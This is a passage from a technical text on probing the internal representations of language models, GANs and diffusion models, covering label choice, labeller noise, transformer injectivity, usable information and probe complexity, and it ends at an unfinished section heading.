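Finding a curve does not by itself identify the concept it belongs to. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied three language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B) as the models added and multiplied numbers below 100. They compared six candidate shapes, including a line, a circle and a helix, with a smooth curve as the baseline. A torus or a "ribbon" (a helix whose radius changes with the number) won all 338 comparisons that had a clear winner.

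Kumar and colleagues then asked whether the shape belongs to the concept itself or comes from a related concept. In $23 \times 17 = 391$, the last digit, 1, depends only on $3 \times 7 = 21$, so a shape that seems to represent the last digit may come from the model's representation of 21. They removed the directions of such related concepts from the activations and fitted the shapes again. If the evidence for a shape grew after the removal, they counted it as the concept's own, and otherwise as inherited. Of 1,330 verdicts, 81% were "inherited".

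That figure needs care because a concept that is a function of another will tend to be classed as inherited, and arithmetic has many such concepts, as Kumar and colleagues say of this example. The classification also depends on which related concepts they listed beforehand. Still, the result shows a gap in the definition of a concept as a function on inputs. "The last digit is 1" and "the product of the last digits is 21" are different functions, but the definition doesn't help decide which of them a curve in the activations represents.

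A model can also represent a concept along a curve without using that curve. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The numbers lay along a curve in the model's activations, but replacing the activations along one straight direction in layer 13 was enough to change the answer. The model compared the two numbers by adding their positions along two such directions into a shared plane. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to comparison and note that the model may use the curve itself for addition or for cyclic concepts.

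## How do language models, diffusion models and GANs fit one definition?

Probing, as defined so far, starts from an input that somebody can label. A language model's prompt is such an input. A GAN starts from a random vector, a few hundred numbers that nobody can label by looking at them. If the GAN generates faces, a label such as "smiling" has to come from the face it produces from that vector.

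A definition that covers every family therefore needs one more symbol. Let $x$ be whatever the investigator draws at the start, $h(x)$ the representation as before, and $y$ the object that carries the label. The expected loss of a probe becomes

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(q(h(x)),\, c(y)\big)\big],$$

where the average now runs over $x$ and $y$ together. If $y = x$, this is the old definition. If $y$ is a fixed function of $x$, say $y = G(x)$, then $c(G(x))$ is also a function of $x$, so the mathematics stays the same, although the label may be much harder to work out from $x$. If chance plays a part between $x$ and $y$, no function of $x$ gives the label, and the most a probe can predict is a probability.

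| Family | Drawn at the start, $x$ | Representation, $h(x)$ | Labelled object, $y$ | Does $x$ settle $y$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | a prompt | one layer at one token position | the prompt, one of its tokens, or the continuation | not if it is a sampled continuation |
| GAN | a random vector | one layer of the generator | the generated image | yes |
| Image diffusion model | starting noise, usually with a prompt | one layer at one denoising step | the final image, or the prompt | for the image, only if the sampler is deterministic |
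| Diffusion language model | a text with some words masked | one layer at one position and one step | the word at a masked position | no, several words may fit |

*From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025) unifies these models differently, treating diffusion models, autoregressive models and several older methods as probabilistic models in which hidden variables explain the observed data. This lets us compare the families as probability distributions. But a probe reads a network's activations, and two networks can produce the same distribution with quite different activations, so probing also needs the layer map $h$.

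### Three labels for one vector

The usual kind of language model is autoregressive, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generating text one token at a time by sampling from conditional distributions. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) writes a single activation vector as $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}(\mathbf{x}, s)$, where $\ell$ is the layer, $s$ is the position in the token sequence $\mathbf{x}$, and $t$ is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in its training. With one frozen model, $t$ drops out and the investigator has to choose $\ell$ and $s$. (In work on diffusion models $t$ usually means the denoising step, which is unrelated.)

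She also has to choose what the label describes. The prompt "The French word for king is" gets a 0 if the label marks whether the prompt is in French, and very probably a 1 if it marks whether the continuation is. If the label marks whether the current token is a verb, it is 1 at the last token. The vector at that token is the same in all three cases. French usually follows French in ordinary text, so a probe trained on such text might have learned either the prompt's language or the continuation's. Prompts like this one are needed to find out which.

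Toxicity has the same ambiguity between input and output, since a model can answer an abusive message politely. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) relates how toxic a model's outputs are to its internal representations.

For concepts of the continuation, the position also shifts by one, because the model uses the vector at position $s$ to predict token $s+1$. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) takes its activations at each position that predicts a token of the completion. For every concept, it averages the activations over 243 completions that express the concept and over 243 neutral ones, and uses the difference between the two averages as a direction for the concept. It builds a second description of the concept from the tokens alone, giving weight 1 to each token that occurs in the positive completions but never in the neutral ones, and weight 0 to the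 rest. If the concept is French, "roi" would probably get weight 1, but "table" would get weight 0 if it appeared in any of the neutral English completions.

### When chance decides the label

Suppose the investigator probes the last token of a prompt and labels the continuation. The model might continue a bilingual prompt in French seven times out of ten. The randomness enters after the layer, when the model draws a token, so the vector is identical all ten times while the label is 1 in seven cases and 0 in three. No probe can predict each draw. The right target is the conditional probability

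$$\eta(h) = P\big(c(y) = 1 \mid h(x) = h\big),$$

which is 0.7 if no other prompt produces the same vector. With no restriction on the hypothesis class, the probe with the lowest log loss outputs exactly $\eta(h)$, and the highest possible accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta,\, 1 - \eta)\big].$$

If half the prompts lead to French with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, this ceiling on a probe's accuracy is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 80\%$.

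The computation before the layer can also be random. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* defines a representation as a "possibly stochastic" function of the text, and the expected loss can average over this randomness too.

An investigator can reduce the randomness in labels in three ways. The first is to make the model always pick the most probable next token, so that the prompt determines the continuation, but then the label describes a single continuation that the model might rarely produce in normal use. The second is to sample many continuations per prompt and use the share in French as the label, which is then a degree between 0 and 1. The third is to probe later. Once the model has sampled "Le roi est", those tokens become part of its input, and the language of the rest is nearly settled. This makes it harder to compare a probe's accuracy at different positions. Accuracy may rise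 from the first generated token to the tenth because less of the text is undecided, even if the layer is no more informative about the undecided part.

### GANs: labels from the finished picture

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) split a GAN's generator $G$ at a layer. The first part maps a random vector $\mathbf{z}$ to a representation $\mathbf{r} = h(\mathbf{z})$, and the second maps $\mathbf{r}$ to the image $f(\mathbf{r}) = G(\mathbf{z})$. They point out that $\mathbf{r}$ must contain the information needed to tell whether the image shows a tree, since the second part produces the image from $\mathbf{r}$ alone, so they ask how $\mathbf{r}$ encodes that information.

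This is a real difference from the image classifiers of Alain and Bengio, whose deeper layers can lose information about the photograph. Every layer of this kind of generator, and even $\mathbf{z}$ itself, settles everything about the picture. (Some other generators, such as StyleGAN, feed extra inputs into later layers, and there one layer alone may not be enough.)

Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs trained on scenes such as kitchens, living rooms and churches. For labels they used a separate segmentation network that can mark the pixels of a picture with any of 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Each unit of a generator layer produces a small heat map. They enlarged the map to the size of the picture, kept the locations above a threshold, and compared these with the pixels that the segmentation network had marked as, say, table. Their score was

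$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both regions}}{\text{pixels in either region}},$$

with both counts averaged over many random vectors. In the terms used for language models, the probe is one coordinate and a threshold, so the hypothesis class is far smaller than the class of linear probes. The concept has also changed its type, because it now labels each pixel instead of the whole image.

One unit in the dining-room generator matched tables of different colours, materials and shapes with an IoU of 0.34. This is a loose fit, but the unit's heat map has a lower resolution than the image and could hardly trace the legs of a chair or table, and the segmentation network also makes mistakes. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in a layer of the living-room generator, 65 of 512 units matched sofas. The natural next step would be a linear probe, which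 can combine all 512 units.

The match between units and concepts changed with depth. In the first of a generator's 14 convolutional layers, almost no units matched objects, though two tended to match ceilings. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and their parts, and from layer 10 on, units matched edges, materials and colours. Each of these layers determines the picture, so the form of the information, rather than its amount, can explain the pattern.

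Bau and colleagues then tested whether the units affect the generated images. When they set a group of tree units in the church generator to zero, trees disappeared and the buildings stayed. Switching off more of these units removed more trees.

*Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) introduced InterFaceGAN, which probes the random vector directly, so the layer map is the identity, $h(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{z}$. The paper assumes that for any yes-or-no attribute, a hyperplane in the space of random vectors separates the samples that have the attribute from those that don't. To check this, it trained five linear support vector machines (linear classifiers whose boundary has the widest margin) on pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. With a Progressive GAN, all five scored over 95% on a validation set of 6,000 faces, and over 75% on the full set of 480,000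 random faces.

The gap in accuracy comes with a change of input distribution. The 6,000 faces had high-confidence attribute scores, so doubtful smiles and half-turned heads were mostly missing. On random faces, the best guarantee for all five attributes is 75% accuracy, well short of "all samples". The true boundary may be curved, or the labels of doubtful faces may be close to arbitrary, and we can't tell which from these figures. Accuracy on random faces also depends on how common an attribute is. If one face in ten wore glasses, answering "no" every time would score 90%.

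The longer version, *InterFaceGAN* (2020), repeats the two figures and adds pictures made by moving a vector "infinitely" far from the boundary, where the two groups look clearly different. It notes that random sampling is very unlikely to produce such vectors. The pictures illustrate what the direction means, but the 75% figure shows how well the probe works on ordinary faces.

### Diffusion models: a different map at every step

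A diffusion model runs the same network many times. At each step, the network takes a noisy picture and estimates the noise, and a procedure called the sampler uses the estimate to produce a slightly cleaner picture for the next step. Each layer $\ell$ therefore defines a family of maps $h_{\ell,t}$ from the starting noise, one for each step $t$.

The equation $f(x) = g(h(x))$ also fails for diffusion models. The sampler computes the next picture from the current noisy picture as well as the network's output. In the U-Net, the network shape that many image diffusion models use, shortcut connections also carry activations around the middle layers. Researchers often probe the narrowest layer, or bottleneck, which Kwon, Jeong and Uh called the "h-space" in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (2023). Its activations at one step do not determine the final image by themselves,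 so Bau and colleagues' argument that the information must be there doesn't apply. A probe on this layer therefore tests whether the information is present as well as what form it has.

Researchers must again choose which label to pair with the activations. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) uses a concept of the input. It prompted Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, with ten concepts in the same 50 sentence templates, changing only the concept word, and recorded activations from the middle block at step 25 of 50. Activations from prompts with the same concept word formed concentrated clusters. This design needs no labeller because the prompt contains the concept word. But the activations come from cross-attention, the part of the network that takes in the prompt, so the clusters could form even if the object was missing from the image.

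Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, labelled the output. They asked whether Stable Diffusion, trained on flat images without explicit depth information, represents the depth of the scene it is drawing. They probed 16 layers at 15 steps, 240 maps in all, and trained a separate linear probe on each for two concepts. One was whether a pixel belongs to a prominent object or to the background, with labels from TRACER, an object-detection network. The other was the pixel's relative depth, with labels from MiDaS, a depth-estimation network. The probe for objects was

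$$\hat d = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Interp}(W h_{\ell,t})\big),$$

where $W$ applies the same weights at every location of the layer, and $\mathrm{Interp}$ enlarges the result to the picture's $512 \times 512$ pixels.

They scored the object masks by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their sizes. At the last step, probes on the layers in the second half of the network had an average Dice coefficient of 0.85, and the root mean squared error for depth was 0.47. With the same probes on a network with randomised weights, the best Dice coefficient was 0.30 and the best depth error was 0.95.

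More surprisingly, the probes already reached 0.84 and 0.53 at step 5, when a person looking at the decoded picture sees mostly noise. TRACER could not find the objects in such early pictures, and MiDaS failed until step 11. That comparison favours the probes, because each was trained on examples from its own step, whereas the two labelling networks were built for clean pictures. In a fairer test, linear probes trained on a layer of the decoder for Stable Diffusion's compressed pictures reached only 0.15 and 0.96 at step 5. The decoder was not built for noisy input either, but its probes at least had the same labels to learn from.

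These results apply only to images that the labellers could handle. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg started with 1,000 generated images and removed offensive or corrupted ones, black-and-white comic art and similar images, and those in which TRACER found no object. Of the remaining 617, they used 246 for training and 371 for testing.

Later, *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies* found that Stable Diffusion's intermediate representations contain a learned code for position in the picture, along with artefacts in the corners. Prominent objects tend to be near the middle, so a per-pixel probe could achieve some accuracy using position alone. Comparison with a randomised network doesn't rule this out, because random weights lack the code learned in training.

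An intervention partly addresses this worry. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg moved each object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels vertically and horizontally, adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the probes' output matched the moved mask, and then let the model finish the picture. The object in the new picture matched the moved mask with a median Dice of 0.69, against 0.46 for their null baseline. The same procedure for depth gave a median error of 0.63 against 1.02. It would be hard to move objects this way using probes that read only position.

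Researchers have since used diffusion features for classification, segmentation, depth estimation and visual reasoning. According to *Revelio* (2025), these uses do not make clear how the model represents the information.

### The same seed with two samplers

Some diffusion samplers are deterministic. With DDIM, a common one, the starting noise (the seed) fixes the final image. Others, such as DDPM, add fresh noise along the way, so one seed can lead to many images. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, used this difference to separate what a representation settles from what a probe can read. They probed the noisy pictures themselves and not the layers of the network. Let $X_t$ be the noisy picture at time $t$, with $X_1$ the seed and $X_0$ the final image, and let $Y = C(X_0)$ be the label that a fixed classifier gives the final image. With a deterministic sampler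 the remaining steps are a function $\Phi_{t \to 0}$, so

$$Y = C\big(\Phi_{t \to 0}(X_t)\big), \qquad H(Y \mid X_t) = 0, \qquad I(X_t; Y) = H(Y).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is mutual information. The noisy picture at any time completely determines the label, so the mutual information is as high for the raw seed as for the finished image and can't be used to find when a smile appears. In the four-point example, too, the layer completely determined concept B, but linear probes did no better than chance under log loss.

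The probes here were much more powerful than linear ones. For faces, Chen, Wei and colleagues used ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 18 layers, and trained a new one for each time and attribute on balanced data. From the seed alone, the probe for "Smiling" was right 60.87% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For comparison they took the finished faces and buried them in fresh noise,

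$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \varepsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the finished face, $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the noise level. At the level of the seed, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is about 0.007, so almost nothing of the face is left, and the probe fell to 50.37%. The seed looks just as noisy, but the sampler ties it to one particular face.

The contrast was starker for handwritten digits, where guessing among the ten classes gives 10% accuracy. Probes on the seed averaged 60.88% with DDIM, but stayed between 9.78% and 10.18% with DDPM, using the same seeds and the same trained network. Under random sampling, each digit probably has close to a one in ten chance of appearing whatever the seed, in which case no probe could do much better than guessing.

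A probe can predict a label poorly even when the label is deterministic. Chen, Wei and colleagues sorted generated pictures of animals and vehicles by how confident the labelling classifier was, and trained separate probes on each tenth. For the most confident tenth, accuracy rose from 47.0% at the seed to 98.3% at the finished picture. For the least confident tenth, it rose from 18.1% to only 41.4%. On the finished pictures, the probe has the same input and architecture as the classifier, so its hypothesis class contains the labelling function, at least approximately. The low accuracy must therefore come from training, which did not find that function with 30,000 examples.

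### What a labeller's mistakes do to the score

Most of these labels come from other neural networks, which make mistakes. Suppose first that the labeller flips 10% of the labels completely at random. A probe that is right about every image will then disagree with one label in ten and score 90%. In general, if a probe's true accuracy is $a$ and the labeller flips a share $\rho$ of the labels, the expected score is

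$$a(1 - \rho) + (1 - a)\rho = \rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,a.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, a true accuracy of 80% is measured as 74%, and 50% stays at 50%. Random flips move accuracies towards 50% but don't change how probes rank, and anyone who knows $\rho$ can recover the true accuracies. This is the earlier case of a random label, with $\eta$ equal to 0.9 or 0.1 for every image.

Real labellers rarely err at random. If a classifier labels every open mouth as a smile, a probe can learn the same mistake and score 100% against those labels while predicting something other than smiling. Random flips made the score too low, but this kind of error makes it too high, and knowing the labeller's error rate isn't enough to correct it.

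It does give limits. In the study by Chen, Wei and colleagues, the labelling classifier agreed with human annotations on 97.98% of real photographs for the attribute "Male", and the probe on finished images agreed with the classifier 96.23% of the time. If the first rate also held for the generated faces, the probe would match a human annotator on at least 94.21% of them (when the two sets of errors never overlap) and at most 98.25% (when they overlap as much as possible). The "if" matters, because classifiers trained on photographs may do worse on generated images. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg gave this as a reason for discarding corrupted pictures. For "Smiling", the classifier's agreement with people was lower, at 92.33%. (People also disagree among themselves about what a smile is, which is a separate problem.)

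### Diffusion models that write

Diffusion models can also generate text, where prompts and noise are no longer neatly separate. A masked diffusion language model starts from a text with some words hidden and fills them in over a series of steps, revising its predictions along the way. Its representation needs indices for layer, position and step.

In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) trained linear probes on the final layer of LLaDA-8B-Base, a diffusion language model. He hid 40% of the tokens in short Wikipedia passages, ran the model for 32 steps, and probed the hidden positions. He trained the probes on 1,000 passages, tested them on 200, and ran the whole procedure three times. Between the first step and the last, the probes' scores rose from 57.9% to 60.2% for part of speech, from 59.8% to 62.3% for a coarse category of meaning, and from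 13.4% to 15.5% for the exact token.

Lu acknowledges that the gap between part-of-speech and exact-token accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The token probe had to choose among about 3,400 tokens, whereas there are only a few parts of speech. Also, 33.4% of the test tokens never occurred in the token probe's training data, so it could not have scored above 66.6% however good the representation was. It reached 23.4% on the tokens it had seen. Lu therefore claims only that coarse labels are easier to read than exact words in this model and set-up.

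The flatness of the curves is more surprising. Probes on image models improve greatly between the first step and the last, while these gain two or three points. One likely reason is that 60% of the tokens are visible from the start, whereas image models start from noise. Those tokens already provide considerable evidence about whether a gap needs a noun. The model's predictions also settle early. On average, its prediction for a hidden number stops changing after 3.4 steps, and its prediction for a punctuation mark after 5. Lu's main experiment also used one probe for all 32 steps, while the image studies trained a new probe for each step. Using a single probe might have hidden some change, but probably not much, since separate probes for each step gave similar scores at the end, 58.6% for part of speech and 14.6% for tokens.

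The steps do differ in how much final accuracy falls when tokens are hidden again. Lu hid 20% of the tokens again partway through and let the model continue. Doing this at the start lowered final accuracy by about one point, but doing it between steps 15 and 18 lowered it by 10 or 11 points, nearly all at the positions he had hidden again. The probe scores barely change over the same steps.

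## Why does the result depend on which probes are allowed?

The diffusion seed example showed that a representation can determine a label that probes often predict incorrectly. Two extreme cases show how much the result depends on the representation and how much on the probes.

Suppose two inputs $x$ and $x'$ have different labels but the same representation, $h(x) = h(x')$. Then every probe, however large, gives both inputs the same output and mislabels at least one of them.

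Now suppose that $h$ is one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always have different representations, and that the hypothesis class contains every function. One of those functions works out which input produced the vector and looks up its label:

$$q(h(x)) = c\big(h^{-1}(h(x))\big) = c(x).$$

This probe is perfectly accurate for any labelling of the inputs, such as whether the text is French or has an even number of letters. It would be equally accurate on an untrained network that was also one-to-one.

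### Language models are almost always one-to-one

The second case is close to the real situation. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) study decoder-only transformers, the standard design for text-generating models. They prove that if the initial weights are random and training takes finitely many gradient descent steps, then with probability one different prompts give different final vectors at the last token.

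The proof uses the squared distance between the vectors for two prompts, as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong kind of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore give the prompts different vectors with probability one. A training step can stretch and bend the space of weights but can't collapse a region with volume into a set without any, so training doesn't create collisions, where two prompts share a vector, either. The researchers found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models.

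Two words with identical embedding vectors would still produce collisions, and rounding numbers to a few bits can too. For a middle layer, the theorem covers all the token vectors together, so it doesn't apply directly to a probe that sees only their average. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers are invertible only when the inputs are restricted, because components such as attention can otherwise map different vectors to the same one.

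The function $h^{-1}$ may also be very complicated. To recover a prompt, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm tries candidate tokens at each position, runs them through the model and checks for a match. A probe that worked this way would need a copy of the language model inside it.

### The argument for the best-performing probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had already reached a similar conclusion through information theory. Let $X$ be a random input, $R = h(X)$ its representation and $C$ its label. They propose that probing should estimate the mutual information

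$$I(C; R) = H(C) - H(C \mid R),$$

where $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(C \mid R)$ is what remains for someone who sees $R$ and can use it in any way at all. The data processing inequality gives $I(C;R) \le I(C;X)$, because the network computes $R$ from $X$. If every representation is unique, one can also compute $X$ from $R$, so the inequality holds in the other direction too and

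$$I(C;R) = I(C;X).$$

The representation contains exactly as much information about the concept as the text does. Pimentel and colleagues call the search for syntax in such representations "nonsensical" under this definition, since the answer is known before the experiment.

They still give advice on choosing a probe. For any probe $q$ that outputs probabilities, the average log loss is

$$H_q(C \mid R) = H(C \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big],$$

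where the last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, $p$, and is never negative. So $H(C) - H_q(C \mid R)$ never exceeds the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate. One should therefore use the best-performing probe, however complex. Hewitt and Liang had asked in 2019 whether a successful probe shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure or has "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues reply that, in terms of information, these are the same thing.

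Their own experiments show how hard this is to put into practice. They compared multilingual BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. For each estimate they trained 50 networks and kept the best. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its vector determines the word and therefore the fastText vector. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, which BERT's vector reduced to 0.23 and fastText's to 0.39. In Turkish, however, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages.

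Pimentel and colleagues attribute the impossible results to finite training data, which makes some functions hard to learn. Even this attempt to allow every function therefore partly measured how easily a probe could extract information. They conclude that the field should study ease of extraction, but they do not define it.

### The case for simple probes

If unrestricted probes can recover everything, an investigator must restrict them to learn anything about the network. In the four-point example, a probe that reads concept B by multiplying the coordinates does the multiplication itself, and the network may never do it. Finding where the product first appears in the network requires the weaker, linear probe.

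How weak should it be? *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes giving the probe the architecture of the component that reads the layer, so that the result measures how much information this component could use. At the last layer of a language model, that component is a linear map followed by a softmax, which justifies a linear probe. A middle layer may feed a small network with a nonlinear step, such as $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Two such units are enough for B, since

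$$\mathrm{relu}(u+v) + \mathrm{relu}(-u-v)$$

is 2 when the coordinates agree and 0 when they don't. By this principle, B is available at that layer even though linear probes can't read it.

People also prefer simple probes because large ones can memorise their training labels. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) gives a bound on this. Suppose that $N$ labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the representations, and that the probe's trained weights can store at most $P$ bits. If the probe reaches training accuracy $a$, then

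$$N\,\big(1 - H_2(a)\big) \le P,$$

where $H_2(a)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $a$. With a capacity of 1,000 bits and 100,000 labels, the probe can get at most about 56% right. A much higher score means that the labels and the representations are related.

For a one-to-one layer, though, any labelling of the inputs is related to the representations, so this conclusion holds before anyone trains a probe. The bound also doesn't account for the probe's own computation. A probe that multiplies $u$ by $v$ needs only one weight and can fit any number of labels for B. So using a small probe on a large dataset guards against memorising, but the probe may still compute the labels itself rather than read them from the layer.

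In some studies, the choice of probes makes little difference to the overall findings. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) used linear probes to look for directions and angles in language models and vision-language models. Nonlinear probes raised the accuracy, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B still outperformed LLaMA2-7B, and Qwen's accuracy still rose over layers 1 to 20 and fell over layers 21 to 28. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), researchers commonly use a fixed linear class, which lets them compare many layers and components on equal terms.

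The argument for simple probes is much weaker when the aim is detection, because someone who wants an alarm for harmful requests doesn't mind whether the network or the probe did the computing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats linear probes as a baseline for new probe designs. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), which follows models' reasoning, uses probes that range from 46 million parameters (for Qwen3-4B) to 86 million (for Gemma-4-31B).

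### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the hypothesis class part of the definition of information. They call it a predictive family and write it $\mathcal{V}$, hence the name V-information. Each member $q$ outputs a probability for every label, either after seeing a representation $r$, written $q[r]$, or after seeing nothing, written $q[\varnothing]$. The usable information from $R$ to $C$ is

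$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to C) = \underbrace{\inf_{q \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q[\varnothing](C)\big]}_{H_{\mathcal V}(C)} \; - \; \underbrace{\inf_{q \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q[R](C)\big]}_{H_{\mathcal V}(C \mid R)}.$$

Here $q[R](C)$ is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. The penalty $-\log_2 q[R](C)$ is 0 bits if that probability is 1, 1 bit if it is one half, and large if it is close to 0. The first term is the lowest average penalty that probes in the class can approach without the representation, and the second is the lowest they can approach with it.

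Xu and colleagues require that, for any prediction a probe in the class $\mathcal V$ can make, the class also contains a probe that makes that prediction for every input. The class of linear probes meets this condition because a probe with all its weights set to zero predicts from its constant term alone. Under this condition, access to the representation can't make the best probe's predictions worse, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

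In the four-point example, half the points have label 1 under either concept, so the first term is 1 bit. The logistic probe $\sigma(ku)$ predicts A with an average loss of about 0.01 bits at $k = 5$, and the loss approaches zero as $k$ grows, so A has 1 bit of usable information. No finite $k$ gives zero loss, which is why the definition uses an infimum rather than a minimum.

For B, a logistic probe computes a score $s = w_1 u + w_2 v + b$ at each point. The scores at the two points where B holds average $b$, and so do the scores at the other two. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so replacing each score by $b$ can't raise the average loss. The best logistic probe therefore has the same output everywhere. The best constant output is one half, which gives a loss of 1 bit, so the usable information is $1 - 1 = 0$. If probes may also use the product $uv$, the class contains $\sigma(kuv)$,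 and the usable information about B is the full 1 bit.

| Hypothesis class | Usable information about A | Usable information about B | Best accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probes | 1 bit | 0 bits | 75% |
| A straight boundary with any probability on each side | 1 bit | 0.31 bits | 75% |
| Logistic probes that may use $uv$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| Every function | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |

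Logistic probes can reach 75% accuracy on B, but under log loss none of them does better than ignoring the layer. For instance, the probe $\sigma(u + v - 1)$ classifies three points correctly but gives the true label at $(-1,-1)$ a probability below 5%. Its average loss is 1.44 bits, which is worse than ignoring the layer. The definition therefore has to specify the loss function.

Even the description "linear, with log loss" does not fully specify which probes are allowed, as the second row of the table shows. The probes in that row draw the same boundary, $u + v = 1$, but may assign any probability to each side. The best choice is 1 at $(+1,+1)$ and one third at the other three points, which gives a loss of 0.69 bits.

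*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a pointwise version of the gain, which compares the penalties with and without the representation for a single input. In the second row, the gain is 1 bit at $(+1,+1)$, 0.42 bits at each of the two points where B is false, and $-0.58$ bits at $(-1,-1)$, where using the layer increases the penalty. The average is 0.31 bits.

### How a layer can add usable information

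Suppose the next layer outputs $(u, v, uv)$. The mutual information with B stays at 1 bit, as the data processing inequality allows, but the usable information about B for logistic probes rises from 0 to 1 bit. If the layer outputs only $uv$, usable information about B rises by the same amount, but all information about A disappears, because $uv$ is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever $u$ is.

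Xu and colleagues illustrate the rise in usable information with encrypted messages. An encrypted message contains as much Shannon information about its subject as the plain text does, but a reader who cannot decrypt it can use almost none of it, so decryption creates usable information. Measuring usable information quantifies Alain and Bengio's explanation of why their linear probes improved with depth.

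*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) extends the measure from single probes to the similarity between two representations. It notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

A baseline takes more care. An investigator might want to know what a layer adds to the plain word vectors, and could subtract one usable information from the other. But take a baseline that consists of $v$ and a representation that consists of $u$, with products allowed. Neither alone reveals anything about B, so the difference is zero, although together they determine it. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead gives the baseline $Z$ to the probe both times:

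$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to C \mid Z) = H_{\mathcal V}(C \mid Z) - H_{\mathcal V}(C \mid Z, R).$$

In this example the answer is 1 bit. The two terms are estimated from the log losses of trained probes, so a badly trained probe can still distort the result.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Usable information is defined relative to a fixed class of probes. An alternative is to try many probes and report how accuracy changes with complexity. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) call a probe Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a frontier, and the area under it, the Pareto hypervolume, summarises a representation in one number. The area is finite only over a bounded range of complexity, and Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting it without the frontier.

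They measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix and by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For other networks, they shuffled the labels and recorded how accurately the probe could fit them on the training set, which directly tests its capacity to memorise. For each combination of language, representation and task, they trained 50 linear probes with constrained rank, 50 with constrained nuclear norm, and 50 networks with zero to five hidden layers.

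The results are evidence against choosing probes for simplicity alone. In part-of-speech tagging, the simplest probes did best with one-hot representations, which identify the word but not its context. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors beat BERT at every level of probe complexity, measured by the nuclear norm. Looking words up in a dictionary built from the training data gives 86% accuracy in English, so identifying the word leaves little else for a simple probe to learn.

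Pimentel and colleagues then moved to a harder task, working out the grammatical tree of a whole sentence, and measured complexity by memorisation.

| Representation | English | Basque | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| fastText | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| One-hot | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The values are hypervolumes. BERT is clearly ahead in English, Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi. This may be because Marathi had by far the smallest training set, about 3,000 words, in the part-of-speech experiments on the same collection of treebanks.

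Using the frontier avoids having to pick one probe class but still requires a measure of complexity. Limiting a probe's rank restricts which functions it can represent, while penalizing its nuclear norm only makes some of them less likely. The recent paper *What are They Thinking?* plots similar curves of probe accuracy against probe size for Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B.

### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

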